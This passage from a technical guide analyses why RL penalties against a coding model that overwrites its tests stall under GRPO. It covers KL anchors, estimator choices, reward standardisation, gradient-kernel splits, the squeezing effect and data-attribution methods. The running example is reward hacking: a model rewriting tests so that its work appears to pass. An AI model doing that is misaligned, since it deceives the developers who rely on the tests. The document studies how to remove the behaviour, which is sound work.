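No finite penalty brings the rate to zero, because $e^{-c/\beta}$ is always positive. Restoring some of the behaviour's probability lowers expected reward by $c$ per unit of probability, but the resulting reduction in KL per unit grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. The formula also gives the penalty needed to reach a chosen rate. For example, going from 20% to 0.1% takes a $c$ of about $5.5\beta$.

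On problems that the model can't solve, the exponent includes more than the penalty, because overwriting earns 2 and an honest failure earns 0. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimum multiplies the odds of overwriting on these problems by $e^{4}$, or about 55, so the trainer should compare the formula's predictions with measured rates for each problem separately.

### How standardised rewards change the balance

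GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ but does not rescale the KL term. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that this is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and weighting the KL term by $\beta\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 1.5, a $\beta$ of 0.5 acts like 0.75. When the rewards in a group differ only by a small penalty, $\sigma$ is small, so the KL term pulls the policy only weakly toward the reference model.

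Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences for rewards with two possible values. If $p_n$ is the probability of the higher reward after round $n$, then

$$p_n=\left[1+\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\epsilon}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the usual small constant in the denominator. In each round, the policy moves to the exact optimum for advantages computed from the previous policy. Mroueh proves that any rate at which this process settles is better than the reference model's.

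To apply the recursion to the penalty, we count a response as a success if it does not overwrite the tests, so $p_{\text{ref}}=0.8$. Standardisation cancels the size of the penalty whenever it acts on a penalty alone. At $\beta=0.5$, the first round reduces overwriting from 20% to 0.17%, compared with 3.3% for an unstandardised penalty of 1. The rewards then vary less in the next round, which weakens the anchor further, and the second round reduces the rate to practically zero. With a very strong anchor of $\beta=5$, the rate still plateaus, at 11.9% compared with 17.0% for the unstandardised penalty.

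The recursion assumes the group's mean and standard deviation are exact, but in practice they are estimated from 16 responses. In a group of that size, a penalised response's advantage cannot fall below −3.87, so the standardised penalty stops growing. At $\beta=0.5$, about 0.011% of responses still overwrite the tests at the optimum.

Labelling errors leave some of the penalised behaviour in place even when groups are very large. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, extend the recursion to rewards that are sometimes wrong and prove that training then settles at a lower success rate. If the detector misses 10% of overwriting and wrongly flags 2% of honest responses, their formula at $\beta=1$ leaves overwriting at about 0.05%, while perfect labels would take it practically to zero. False alarms keep the rewards varying after the behaviour has become rare,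 so the standard deviation cannot shrink and the standardised penalty cannot keep growing.

### KL in the reward and KL in the loss

These results assume that training follows the true gradient of the KL divergence. Many implementations don't. They estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, with formulas that practitioners call K1, K2 and K3. Let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

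$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u.$$

A trainer can treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract $\beta$ times it from the reward, or add $\beta$ times the estimate to the loss and differentiate through it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that both choices matter, because an estimator with the right average value can have a gradient with the wrong average.

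The table gives the coefficient that each version adds to a sampled token's gradient, in units of $\beta$, when the token has become less likely than under the reference model. A positive coefficient works against the penalty. For the versions included in the reward, the figures assume that no other token in the response has changed in probability.

| Estimator and place | Half as likely | A tenth as likely | A hundredth as likely |
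|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.7 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| K2 in the loss | +0.7 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | +1 | +9 | +99 |
| K1 in the loss | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.3 | −6.7 | −94 |

K1 in the reward has the correct average gradient, but it sums the log-ratios over the whole response, so a change in the model's opening remarks also affects the pull on the command that overwrites the tests. K1 in the loss pushes every sampled token down by the same amount. These pushes average to zero, so they add noise without holding the model near the reference. K3 in the reward pushes a penalised token down harder as the token becomes less likely.

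Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training partly or completely collapsed with K3 in the reward at every $\beta$ they tried, and was unstable with K1 in the loss at several values. It was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward gave the better models. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work that recommends K2 because K3's gradient is biased.

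GRPO's choice, K3 in the loss, is stable but has a different optimum. Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient matches that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Training then settles where

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

with $A(y)$ the response's average advantage. For a penalised response the denominator exceeds 1, but it grows only in proportion to the penalty, where the closed-form optimum has an exponential. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same kind of optimum for this reversed divergence.

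The difference is large at ordinary settings. The next table assumes that a single token determines whether the model overwrites the tests, that the reference rate is 20%, and that $c=1$ is the only difference in reward.

| $\beta$ | True KL, rewards not divided | K3 in the loss, rewards not divided | K3 in the loss, standardised in groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | practically 0 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
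| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 7.0% | 2.5% |

Someone who applies the exponential formula to a standard GRPO run with $\beta=0.04$ would therefore wrongly rule out the anchor as the cause of a plateau at 0.2%. Vojnovic and Yun restore the exponential formula by multiplying the K3 term by the importance ratio and differentiating through both.

### Who still uses an anchor, and why

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) finds a KL term in most papers, but some methods drop all regularisation and rely on clipping, filtered sampling and reward normalisation. Lambert notes that many reasoning projects set $\beta$ to zero. In November 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues still saw little consensus on core algorithmic choices among the leading open models (*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*). Some newer methods change the reference model instead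 of removing it. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the policy that generated the samples as the reference, which limits how much the policy changes in each round without holding it to its original behaviour.

Developers keep an anchor partly for stability. When Shah and colleagues trained on samples from policies several updates old, runs that were unstable without a KL term became stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the term in long reasoning runs because it preserved entropy and reduced overfitting to spurious rewards. Developers also want to keep what the model could already do. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study a simple model with one old and one new behaviour, and show that one reward-seeking method can lose the old behaviour completely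 if its anchor is too weak. But the anchor preserves bad habits as well as skills, including the coding model's tendency to overwrite tests along with its grammar.

A small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee diversity either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network can't represent the ideal policy, a small $\beta$ can push it towards a few valid answers, although this is a qualitative prediction.

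Resetting the reference model to a recent copy of the policy lets the behaviour keep declining while still limiting how far the policy moves from the reference. If training reaches the closed-form optimum before each reset, each stage multiplies the behaviour's odds by $e^{-c/\beta}$. With $c=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, overwriting falls from 20% to 3.3%, then 0.46%, then 0.06%. Keeping the original reference and dividing $\beta$ by 2 in the second stage and by 3 in the third gives the same optima. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such a schedule did better than a fixed $\beta$ but worse than resets. The trainer should measure the behaviour before each reset, because a reset made after overwriting has become more common pulls the policy towards the higher rate.

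### Testing whether the anchor causes a plateau

When the policy equals the reference model, the KL gradient is zero on average. The KL term therefore can't explain why a behaviour never declined at all, unless the run started from a model other than the reference. If overwriting has become more common than in the reference model, the KL term and the penalty both push it down.

If a behaviour's probability fell and then levelled off, the trainer can log two coefficients for each token in the behaviour span, one from the advantage and one from the KL term, using the same length weights and masks as in the loss. At an optimum where the KL term holds the behaviour in place, the two cancel on average at the token that decides whether the behaviour occurs. With K3 in the loss and $\beta=0.04$, the KL term cancels an advantage of −3.87 when the reference model gives the token about 98 times the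 policy's probability. If the KL term's coefficient is only a hundredth the size of the penalty's, something else is keeping the behaviour's probability from falling further.

A replay from the plateau checkpoint with $\beta=0$ tests whether the KL term is holding the behaviour in place. If it is, the span's log-probability should fall further than in the unchanged replay. Because of Adam's momentum, several steps give a clearer result than one. A second replay can use another reference model, such as a copy that was fine-tuned on honest solutions and overwrites the tests only 1% of the time. If the policy's rate is 2.5%, the KL term should then push overwriting down.

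Changing $\beta$ for longer shows whether the height of the plateau depends on $\beta$. The trainer continues the run from the same checkpoint in two branches, one with $\beta$ at 0.5 and one at 0.25. For the penalty-only case, the closed form predicts that halving $\beta$ lowers the plateau from 3.3% to 0.46%. With K3 in the loss and standardised groups of 16, the predicted fall is from 2.5% to 1.3%. If both branches stay at the same rate for hundreds of updates, the anchor is probably not causing the plateau.

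### A plateau can also be slow learning

A curve can be flat before training has reached an optimum. Suppose the coding model overwrites the tests in 70% of its responses to a problem and earns a reward of 2, fails honestly in 28% and earns 0, and solves the problem in 2% and earns 3. A small exact gradient step on the logits makes honest solutions slightly less likely, even though they earn the most. This happens because overwriting also earns more than the average reward of 1.46, and it is so common that its logit rises much faster than the logit for honest solutions.

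Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can become extreme by constructing a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE first makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward rises. The reward then plateaus for a long time because the gradient has almost vanished. The number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This happens even with exact gradients, and an anchor to the starting model doesn't prevent it. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a long plateau with little noise isn't necessarily the optimum. In their simulation of a similar problem, resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided the plateau.

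Accuracy in Mroueh's own experiment also rose less than the theory predicts. On school mathematics problems with $\beta=0.1$, the recursion predicts almost certain success on any problem that the reference model solves a fifth of the time. One pass through the training data raised average test accuracy from 21% to 37.5%. As predicted, accuracy hardly improved on problems that the reference model never solved. Mroueh attributes the rest of the gap to computational and statistical errors.

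The trainer can tell the two kinds of plateau apart by lowering the behaviour's rate and then resuming training. If overwriting has levelled off at 2.5%, the trainer fine-tunes a copy of the policy on honest solutions until the rate is 0.5%, then resumes the original training with the same reference model, penalty and $\beta$. If the rate climbs back towards 2.5%, the training objective is causing the plateau. If it stays near 0.5% or keeps falling, the earlier plateau was probably due to slow learning. At a rate of 0.5%, about one in thirteen groups of 16 contains the behaviour, so each batch needs many groups. At much lower rates, so few batches contain the behaviour that its rate changes slowly even without a reference model.

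## How other episodes in the batch push the behaviour back up

Overwriting can become more likely even when the penalty has the right sign, reaches the right tokens, and isn't limited by clipping or an anchor. The other episodes in the batch change the same weights, and some may raise the probability that the penalty lowers. The trainer can calculate how much each episode changes that probability.

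### Splitting one update by episode

To first order, one episode changes the log-probability of another text by its advantage times an inner product of gradients, and over a batch these effects add up. With $g_i$ the gradient of episode $i$'s log-probability, a saved text $b$ changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(b)\approx\eta\sum_i A_i\,K(b,i),\qquad K(b,i)=g_b\cdot g_i.$$

The inner product $K(b,i)$, called the *kernel*, is positive if making episode $i$ more likely also makes $b$ more likely. It can exceed 1, so a sibling with a large gradient can affect $b$ more than $b$ affects itself.

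Suppose one response $b$ in a group of 16 overwrites the tests, and the kernel is scaled so that $b$'s kernel with itself is 1. Its contribution then equals its advantage, −3.87. The other 15 responses each have an advantage of +0.258. If their kernels with $b$ are all 0.3, together they contribute $15\times0.258\times0.3=+1.16$, which undoes 30% of the penalty. If their kernels are all 1, they undo all of it. Because the advantages add up to zero, adding the same number to all 16 kernels would change nothing, so only the gap between 1 and the other responses' kernels matters.

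If the penalty is the only difference in reward and all tokens have equal weight, siblings can undo the penalty in one batch by chance, but averaged over many batches, the updates from a problem still lower the rate of overwriting on that problem. This is because the kernel with any fixed text averages zero over all the responses the policy might write to a prompt, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

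A lasting push in the wrong direction usually needs another source, and the reward for solving the task is an obvious one. In the earlier group of eight honest failures, four honest solutions and four overwriting responses, reading the test file might help the model solve the problem, and the overwriting responses might also begin by opening this file. An overwriting response might then have a kernel of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the other three overwriting responses, 0.5 with the honest solutions and 0 with the failures.

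| Penalty | Contribution of overwriting responses | Contribution of honest solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.62 | +3.46 | +1.85 |
| 4 | −2.80 | +3.33 | +0.53 |
| 10 | −4.57 | +2.18 | −2.39 |

At penalties of 3 and 4, every overwriting response has a negative advantage, yet the overwriting text still becomes more likely. A negative advantage is therefore necessary but not sufficient to make the text less likely. A penalty of 10 is large enough to do so here, but it also rewards honest failures.

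Real updates follow this split only approximately. Under Adam's scaling, the kernel becomes

$$K_{\text{Adam}}(b,i)=\sum_w\frac{g_{b,w}\,g_{i,w}}{\sqrt{v_w}+\epsilon},$$

where $w$ runs over the weights and $v$ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. This average includes the current batch, so removing one episode slightly changes the contributions of all the others. Momentum adds a term from earlier batches. Ratio clipping removes individual tokens from the sum, while gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when it is too long, scales all the contributions equally. The formula also ignores curvature, and that error grows with the square of the step. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, considers it negligible in practice because learning rates are small.

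### What makes a kernel large

Ren and Sutherland break the effect of one training example into three factors. For a single next token, with training context $x_u$ and observed context $x_o$, they write

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;\mathcal A(x_o)\;\mathcal K(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal G(x_u,y_u).$$

From right to left, $\mathcal G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context. The matrix $\mathcal K$ maps a change in those logits to a change in the logits in the observed context. $\mathcal A$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting their average under the policy. For longer texts, the effects of all the training tokens add up. Tomihari derives the same split for reinforcement learning, where each episode's reward multiplies its contribution.

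In the network's last layer, with everything below it fixed, the kernel between token $b$ in hidden state $h$ and token $a$ in hidden state $h'$ is

$$(h\cdot h')\;(e_b-\pi)\cdot(e_a-\pi').$$

Here $e_b$ has a 1 at token $b$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the next-token probabilities in the two contexts. When the model chooses between overwriting, at 20%, and an honest solution, at 80%, the second factor is $(0.8,-0.8)\cdot(-0.2,0.2)=-0.32$, so rewarding the honest choice lowers the probability of overwriting. Honest siblings therefore reinforce the penalty at the decision itself, but counteract it through the text they share with the overwriting response.

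Hidden states are often similar even in unrelated texts. Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between samples in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If no two hidden states have a negative inner product, the last-layer part of an update raises a rewarded token more than any other token in every context. If an honest solution includes the command that opens the test file, rewarding that command would therefore make it more likely elsewhere. Tomihari argues that finer distinctions between samples come from the rest of the network, so last-layer kernels alone can overstate how far an update spreads.

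The overall rate of overwriting needs its own formula. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the total probability of a set of responses changes. Applied to overwriting, let $q$ be the probability that the model will overwrite the tests, given the text so far. A small change $\Delta z$ in the next token's logits changes $q$ by about

$$q(1-q)\,(\tilde\pi^{+}-\tilde\pi^{-})\cdot\Delta z,$$

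where $\tilde\pi^{+}$ is the distribution of the next token in continuations that overwrite the tests and $\tilde\pi^{-}$ is the distribution in those that don't. The change in the overall rate is the sum over all such points, weighted by how often the policy reaches them. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when the outcome is open, 0.01 when overwriting is 99% certain and zero once it has happened. Siblings that share only the closing remarks can raise a saved text's log-probability without affecting the rate. Huang and colleagues go on to study supervised fine-tuning, but this step holds for any small change in the logits.

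Full kernels take a lot of compute to calculate, and some researchers simplify the calculation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies Ren and Sutherland's decomposition only to the first token of each response. Analysing only the first token may suit refusals, which often start with a recognisable phrase, but it would miss a decision to overwrite tests halfway through an agent episode.

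### The squeezing effect

The same formulas show where a penalised token's probability goes. With an advantage of −1 on token $y$, and considering only the last layer, another token $i$ in the same context changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi_i\approx\eta'\Big(\pi_i+\pi_y-\sum_j\pi_j^2\Big),$$

where $\eta'$ is the step size times the squared length of the hidden state. A token gains only if its probability exceeds $\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi_y$. The table applies this to two invented distributions over four tokens, with changes in units of $\eta'$.

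| Token | Probability, case 1 | Change | Probability, case 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 2% | −1.77 | 50% | −0.37 |
| Likeliest alternative | 90% | +0.11 | 30% | +0.44 |
| Second alternative | 5% | −0.74 | 15% | +0.29 |
| Third alternative | 3% | −0.76 | 5% | +0.19 |

In the second case, all the alternatives gain. In the first, penalising an unlikely token also lowers two unpenalised tokens, and the most likely token gains the probability that all three lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that, with the layers below fixed, the penalised token always falls and the most likely alternative always rises. The remaining tokens tend to fall when the distribution is peaked and the penalised token is unlikely.

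In the DPO runs where every tracked response lost probability, the log-probability of the text made of the most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Supervised training had raised that of the preferred responses more slowly, from −130 to −90. The proposed remedy was to train the model on both the rejected and the preferred responses before DPO, so that the responses DPO penalised were no longer so unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude chose them in 60%.

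Few developers would want to train a coding model to overwrite tests before penalising it for doing so. GRPO has less need of this remedy because it penalises the policy's own samples, and honest responses in the same group that reach the same context push against squeezing. But the danger of squeezing grows as the penalty makes overwriting rarer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient DPO fails to shrink enough even though the loss on them is already small. GRPO's standardisation enlarges the gradient instead. When only one response in 16 overwrites the tests, its advantage is −3.87, the largest magnitude possible in a group of that size. If the likeliest alternative at that point is another way of overwriting the tests, the penalty makes that alternative more common.

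### Likelihood displacement in GRPO

*Likelihood displacement* occurs when training on good and bad responses makes the good ones less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* extends the term to cases where the probability of right answers barely rises, which it calls *lazy* likelihood displacement. In its one-step test on mathematics questions, the probability of right answers rose least when the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

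The paper explains this with the last-layer kernel. It scores each question by adding up the kernels between right and wrong answers and subtracting those between right answers, with weights that depend on the success rate. To test the score, it compares the ten highest-scoring questions with the ten where right answers gained least. The two lists shared five questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and six for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while a random ranking would give about two.

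The proposed fix reduces the penalty on a token in a wrong answer when the token's kernel with the right answers exceeds a threshold. In the one-step test, setting the penalty on those tokens to zero made right answers gain more than under GRPO on every question. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. In full training runs on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the average score on five benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The smaller gains may be chance, because one of the benchmarks has only 30 questions and one more right answer on it adds 0.7 points to the average.

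These results concern wrong answers, so they apply to overwriting only by analogy. The symmetry of the kernel does carry over, so if penalising one text pushes down the probability of another, rewarding the second pushes up the probability of the first. The size of the effect may differ a good deal, because a wrong proof can share most of its steps with a right one, while a command that replaces the test file has no counterpart in an honest solution. The fix could also backfire because, like a penalty confined to the behaviour span, it would let the siblings' rewards reinforce the tokens that overwriting and honest responses share.

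*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* tracks the problem over whole training runs in which models learned to answer questions with a search engine. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probability of correct responses fell slowly between steps 60 and 120, while the reward was still rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients surged and training collapsed. The paper repeated the one-step test at several stages, using those of the first 50 training questions that received both right and wrong answers. Between steps 120 and 140, right answers became less likely on more than half of these questions.

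Many of the penalised episodes had started well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers retrieved the same documents as a search in a correct answer. GRPO penalised these good searches along with the mistakes that followed, and the probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second. An agent that overwrites tests may also begin with sensible steps, so this case is closer to the coding model than the mathematics answers are. However, the study penalised wrong answers in general rather than a particular behaviour.

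To prevent the collapse, the paper adds a loss term that applies when an action's total log-probability has fallen, and only to the tokens responsible for the fall. With a weight of 0.01, the collapse came at about step 220 instead of step 200, and with a weight of 0.2 it didn't happen. The average score on seven question-answering benchmarks was 0.441 with the added term and 0.336 with plain GRPO for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 0.480 and 0.350 respectively for the 7-billion-parameter base model. The plain GRPO scores are published results from the best checkpoint before collapse. The experiment supports the view that falling probabilities help cause the collapse, but a term that resists such falls might also delay a collapse that has another cause, such as the mismatch between engines that other researchers blame.

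Anyone who combines this term with a penalty should check which episodes it applies to, because it covers every response with an advantage of zero or more. When all 16 responses overwrite the tests, all their advantages are zero, so the term counteracts any update that would make overwriting less likely.

### Rewards and penalties that nearly cancel

A small change in log-probability can be the net result of two large, opposing contributions. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* separates positive from negative advantages in PPO and GRPO, and also separates the two halves of the DPO loss. It takes responses from the final model as targets and, at earlier checkpoints, computes the inner product of each part's gradient with the gradient of the targets' log-probability. The positive part consistently pushed towards the final responses and the negative part pushed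 away from them, so the total was small compared with either part. GRPO showed this pattern in function calling, simulated retail conversations and mathematics.

The paper interprets the negative part as a way to sustain exploration. It also warns that the squeezing effect describes a single update and should not be used to explain a whole run, because rewards and penalties interact as the model changes. That is a fair objection to using the table above to predict the probability of overwriting after a thousand steps.

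Its proposed methods multiply the negative part by a factor that can vary during training, and they scored higher than the standard versions in every comparison. But the chosen factors give little guidance on penalties. The best setting weakened the negative part by 10% on mathematics, strengthened it in the retail task, and weakened it by at most 0.1% in function calling, which seems too little to explain an improvement. The rewards measured success at a task, so here too the link to unwanted behaviour is an analogy.

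The paper's check of the method is more useful for diagnosis. At successive checkpoints, it compared the inner product with the exact change after one gradient update, for DPO and for PPO, and found a squared correlation close to 1. A high correlation shows that the predictions rise and fall with the measured changes, but not that their sizes match, so the trainer still has to compare predicted and measured changes in each run.

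### Computing the split on a real batch

A separate gradient for every episode is impractical. For a model with 4 billion weights, one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes 16 gigabytes, and a batch may hold thousands of episodes. A small nudge to the weights gives the same information:

1. Restore the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch, as for a replay.
2. Compute the gradient of the average log-probability of a few hundred overwriting episodes that the current policy wrote. To first order, a change in this average equals the change in the logarithm of the overwriting rate.
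3. Divide each entry of that gradient by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$, using the values of $v$ from the real step. Call the result $s$.
4. Move the weights a tiny distance $\delta$ along $s$ and score every token in the batch. Then move them the same distance the other way from the starting point and score again. The difference between the two scores, divided by $2\delta$, is the token's kernel with overwriting.
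5. Multiply each kernel by the token's logged coefficient from the loss, by the learning rate and by the current gradient's share of Adam's running average, usually a tenth. Add up the results separately for overwriting episodes, honest solutions and honest failures.
6. Do the same for the KL term's coefficients, and add the contributions of momentum and weight decay.

The fourth step works because the slope of an episode's log-probability along $s$ is exactly its kernel under Adam's scaling. The step needs 32-bit weights throughout, or rounding may erase the small change to them.

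Suppose overwriting episodes contribute −0.06 nats, honest solutions +0.05, the KL term +0.01 and momentum −0.10, for a total of −0.10. If re-scoring before and after the update shows a fall of about 0.10 nats, the split accounts for the change. The batch's own contributions cancel, so the whole fall comes from earlier gradients through momentum.

A gap well above the scoring noise can have several causes:

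- **The step was too large.** Repeat the update at half the learning rate. If curvature is to blame, the gap should shrink to about a quarter.
- **The split leaves out part of the optimiser.** Missing momentum or gradient clipping can change the total a great deal, and a smaller learning rate won't remove the error in proportion to the total.
- **The logged coefficients differ from those in the loss.** A mask or a length divisor may have changed after the software wrote the log.
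- **The measurement covers more than one step.** Four optimiser steps on a batch need four splits, each with its own ratios and clipping flags.
- **Rounding or a second engine distorted the scores.** If the split predicts a fall and the measured change is zero, re-score with the 32-bit weights.

When the totals agree, the trainer should repeat the split on perhaps twenty batches. If the contribution of honest solutions keeps changing sign, it is mostly sampling noise, and larger batches will reduce it. If the contribution stays positive, the task reward is reinforcing something that honest solutions share with overwriting. The trainer can look for this shared feature in the tokens with the largest positive contributions, then replay the update with a larger penalty to see whether the total turns negative.

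## Tracing a change to particular episodes

Splitting one update by episode shows how each episode changed the probability of overwriting the tests at that step. But a run has hundreds or thousands of steps, and if a coding model still overwrites the tests at the end, its trainer may want to know which episodes caused or sustained the behaviour. Researchers call finding these episodes *data attribution*. Most methods add up inner products of gradients over many steps. They can easily rank episodes, but there is limited evidence that the top-ranked ones caused the behaviour.

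### Adding up gradient similarity over a run

The best-known method, TracIn, comes from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In its ideal form, the model trains on one example at a time, and each example gets credit for the change in loss that its own step causes on a chosen test example. These credits add up exactly to the total change over training. Batches have no such natural split, so TracIn uses the first-order approximation. For a saved overwriting text $b$, the score of episode $i$ is

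$$I(i,b)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\;u_{i,t}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_t}(b),$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is what the episode added to the update at step $t$, after masks and clipping. A positive score means that the episode made $b$ more likely. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and measured changes in loss at single steps.

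Computing these gradients at every step usually takes too much compute, so the standard version computes the inner product at a few saved checkpoints and sums the results. This suits supervised training, which reuses every example on each pass through the data. In GRPO, the trainer uses an episode in one batch and then discards it, so a sum over ten checkpoints estimates the effect the episode would have had if the trainer had reused it at all ten. To estimate the actual effect, the trainer should use only the checkpoint nearest to the step that included the episode.

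Reinforcement learning further complicates attribution because earlier episodes influence what the policy writes later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by limiting attribution to one round of PPO, meaning one set of fresh samples and the updates made on it. It measures each record's influence on either the log-probability of a particular action or a stand-in for the expected reward. In a simple navigation game, many of the records that most harmed the expected reward had advantages with the wrong sign, so PPO was reinforcing moves away from the goal. But attribution within a single round cannot measure the effect of an episode from 500 updates earlier. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a high score is not an estimate of what would have happened without the record.

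### Following an episode past its own update

An episode's immediate effect can differ from its effect on the finished model. Suppose the penalty is 2, and at step 40 the coding model opens the test file, reads it and solves the problem honestly. The update raises the log-probability of a saved overwriting text by 0.01 nats, because that text also begins by opening the file. TracIn therefore counts the honest episode as promoting overwriting. But the episode also helps the model solve more problems of this kind. Once more than a third of the other responses in a group are honest solutions, an overwriting response has a negative advantage. By step 400, the honest episode may have made overwriting less likely.

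RL-IF, a method that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, published in October, is meant to capture such delayed effects. Let $\Delta$ be the shift in the weights that results from leaving one sample out of one update. At each later step, the shift becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=(I-\eta H)\,\Delta+B\,\Delta_{0}.$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss on that step's batch, and $\Delta_0$ is the shift at the time the policy sampled the batch. $B$ describes how changing the sampling policy alters the average update. The first term captures the sample's influence through later updates, and the second captures its influence through later sampling. For example, if $\eta H$ is 0.01 in some direction, the first term alone leaves 37% of the shift in that direction after 100 steps.

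Liu and colleagues compared RL-IF with TracIn on two simulated robots trained with PPO for two rounds. They chose 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, removed each subset in turn and retrained 32 times, with the changed policy collecting new data. The table gives the rank correlation between the summed scores of a subset and the measured effect of removing it.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
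| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, later updates and later sampling | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Accounting for the later updates improved the scores, but accounting for the later sampling added almost nothing. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Noise in the retraining probably explains some of the disagreement, but a trainer could not rely on such scores to pick out individual episodes.

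The result also does not rule out an important role for sampling in longer runs, since the changed policy can collect different data in only one of the two rounds. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, including the sampling term raised the correlation with the effect of removing single records from 0.46 to 0.69. TracIn reached 0.54. The standard errors for 0.46 and 0.54 are about 0.16. The learning rate there was 50 times as high as for the robots, and the loss was much less curved. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling path dominates. It seems likely to do so when a behaviour reinforces itself, because every rewarded overwriting episode leads the policy to produce more of them, which the trainer may then reward again.

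TracIn and RL-IF in their usual form also introduce error by assuming plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the effect of this assumption in supervised training by leaving examples out of single updates and replaying the rest of the run. For Llama 3.2-1B at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the measured effects, while scores based on AdamW's update rule had 0.67. At $6\times10^{-6}$, the correlations dropped to 0.16 and 0.28. The error also grows with the number of steps between the example and the end of training, so the scores are least reliable for early episodes, which may be the ones that first taught the behaviour.

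### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Testing an attribution method requires a behaviour whose cause is already known. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted one in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and released the test as BehaviorTrace. The behaviour was answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples, repeated over 200 steps, gave the model an initial association between the two. Nautiyal then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with four responses per group. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses were eligible for a bonus of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". The responses that received the bonus, about 1,400 to 1,500 out of 16,000, are the known cause, so a good attribution method should rank them highest.

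In a first test, every episode in a training step shared that step's gradient. Nautiyal ranked all the episodes, took as many from the top as had received the bonus, and counted how many of these had received it. One of the rankings used only the size of the gradient and no information about the behaviour.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
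| TracIn over checkpoints | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The targeted methods scored more than four times chance, but ranking episodes by gradient size did about as well. Only groups with unequal rewards contribute a gradient, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients mark the steps in which the bonus was active, regardless of what the policy learned from them. Among the episodes of the first 200 steps, where chance is 43% to 47%, every method, including a random ranking, came within about 3 percentage points of chance. None could have done much better, because all episodes in a step had the same gradient. A method limited to a recent window of episodes, modelled on the local approach, found none of the right episodes because they all came early.

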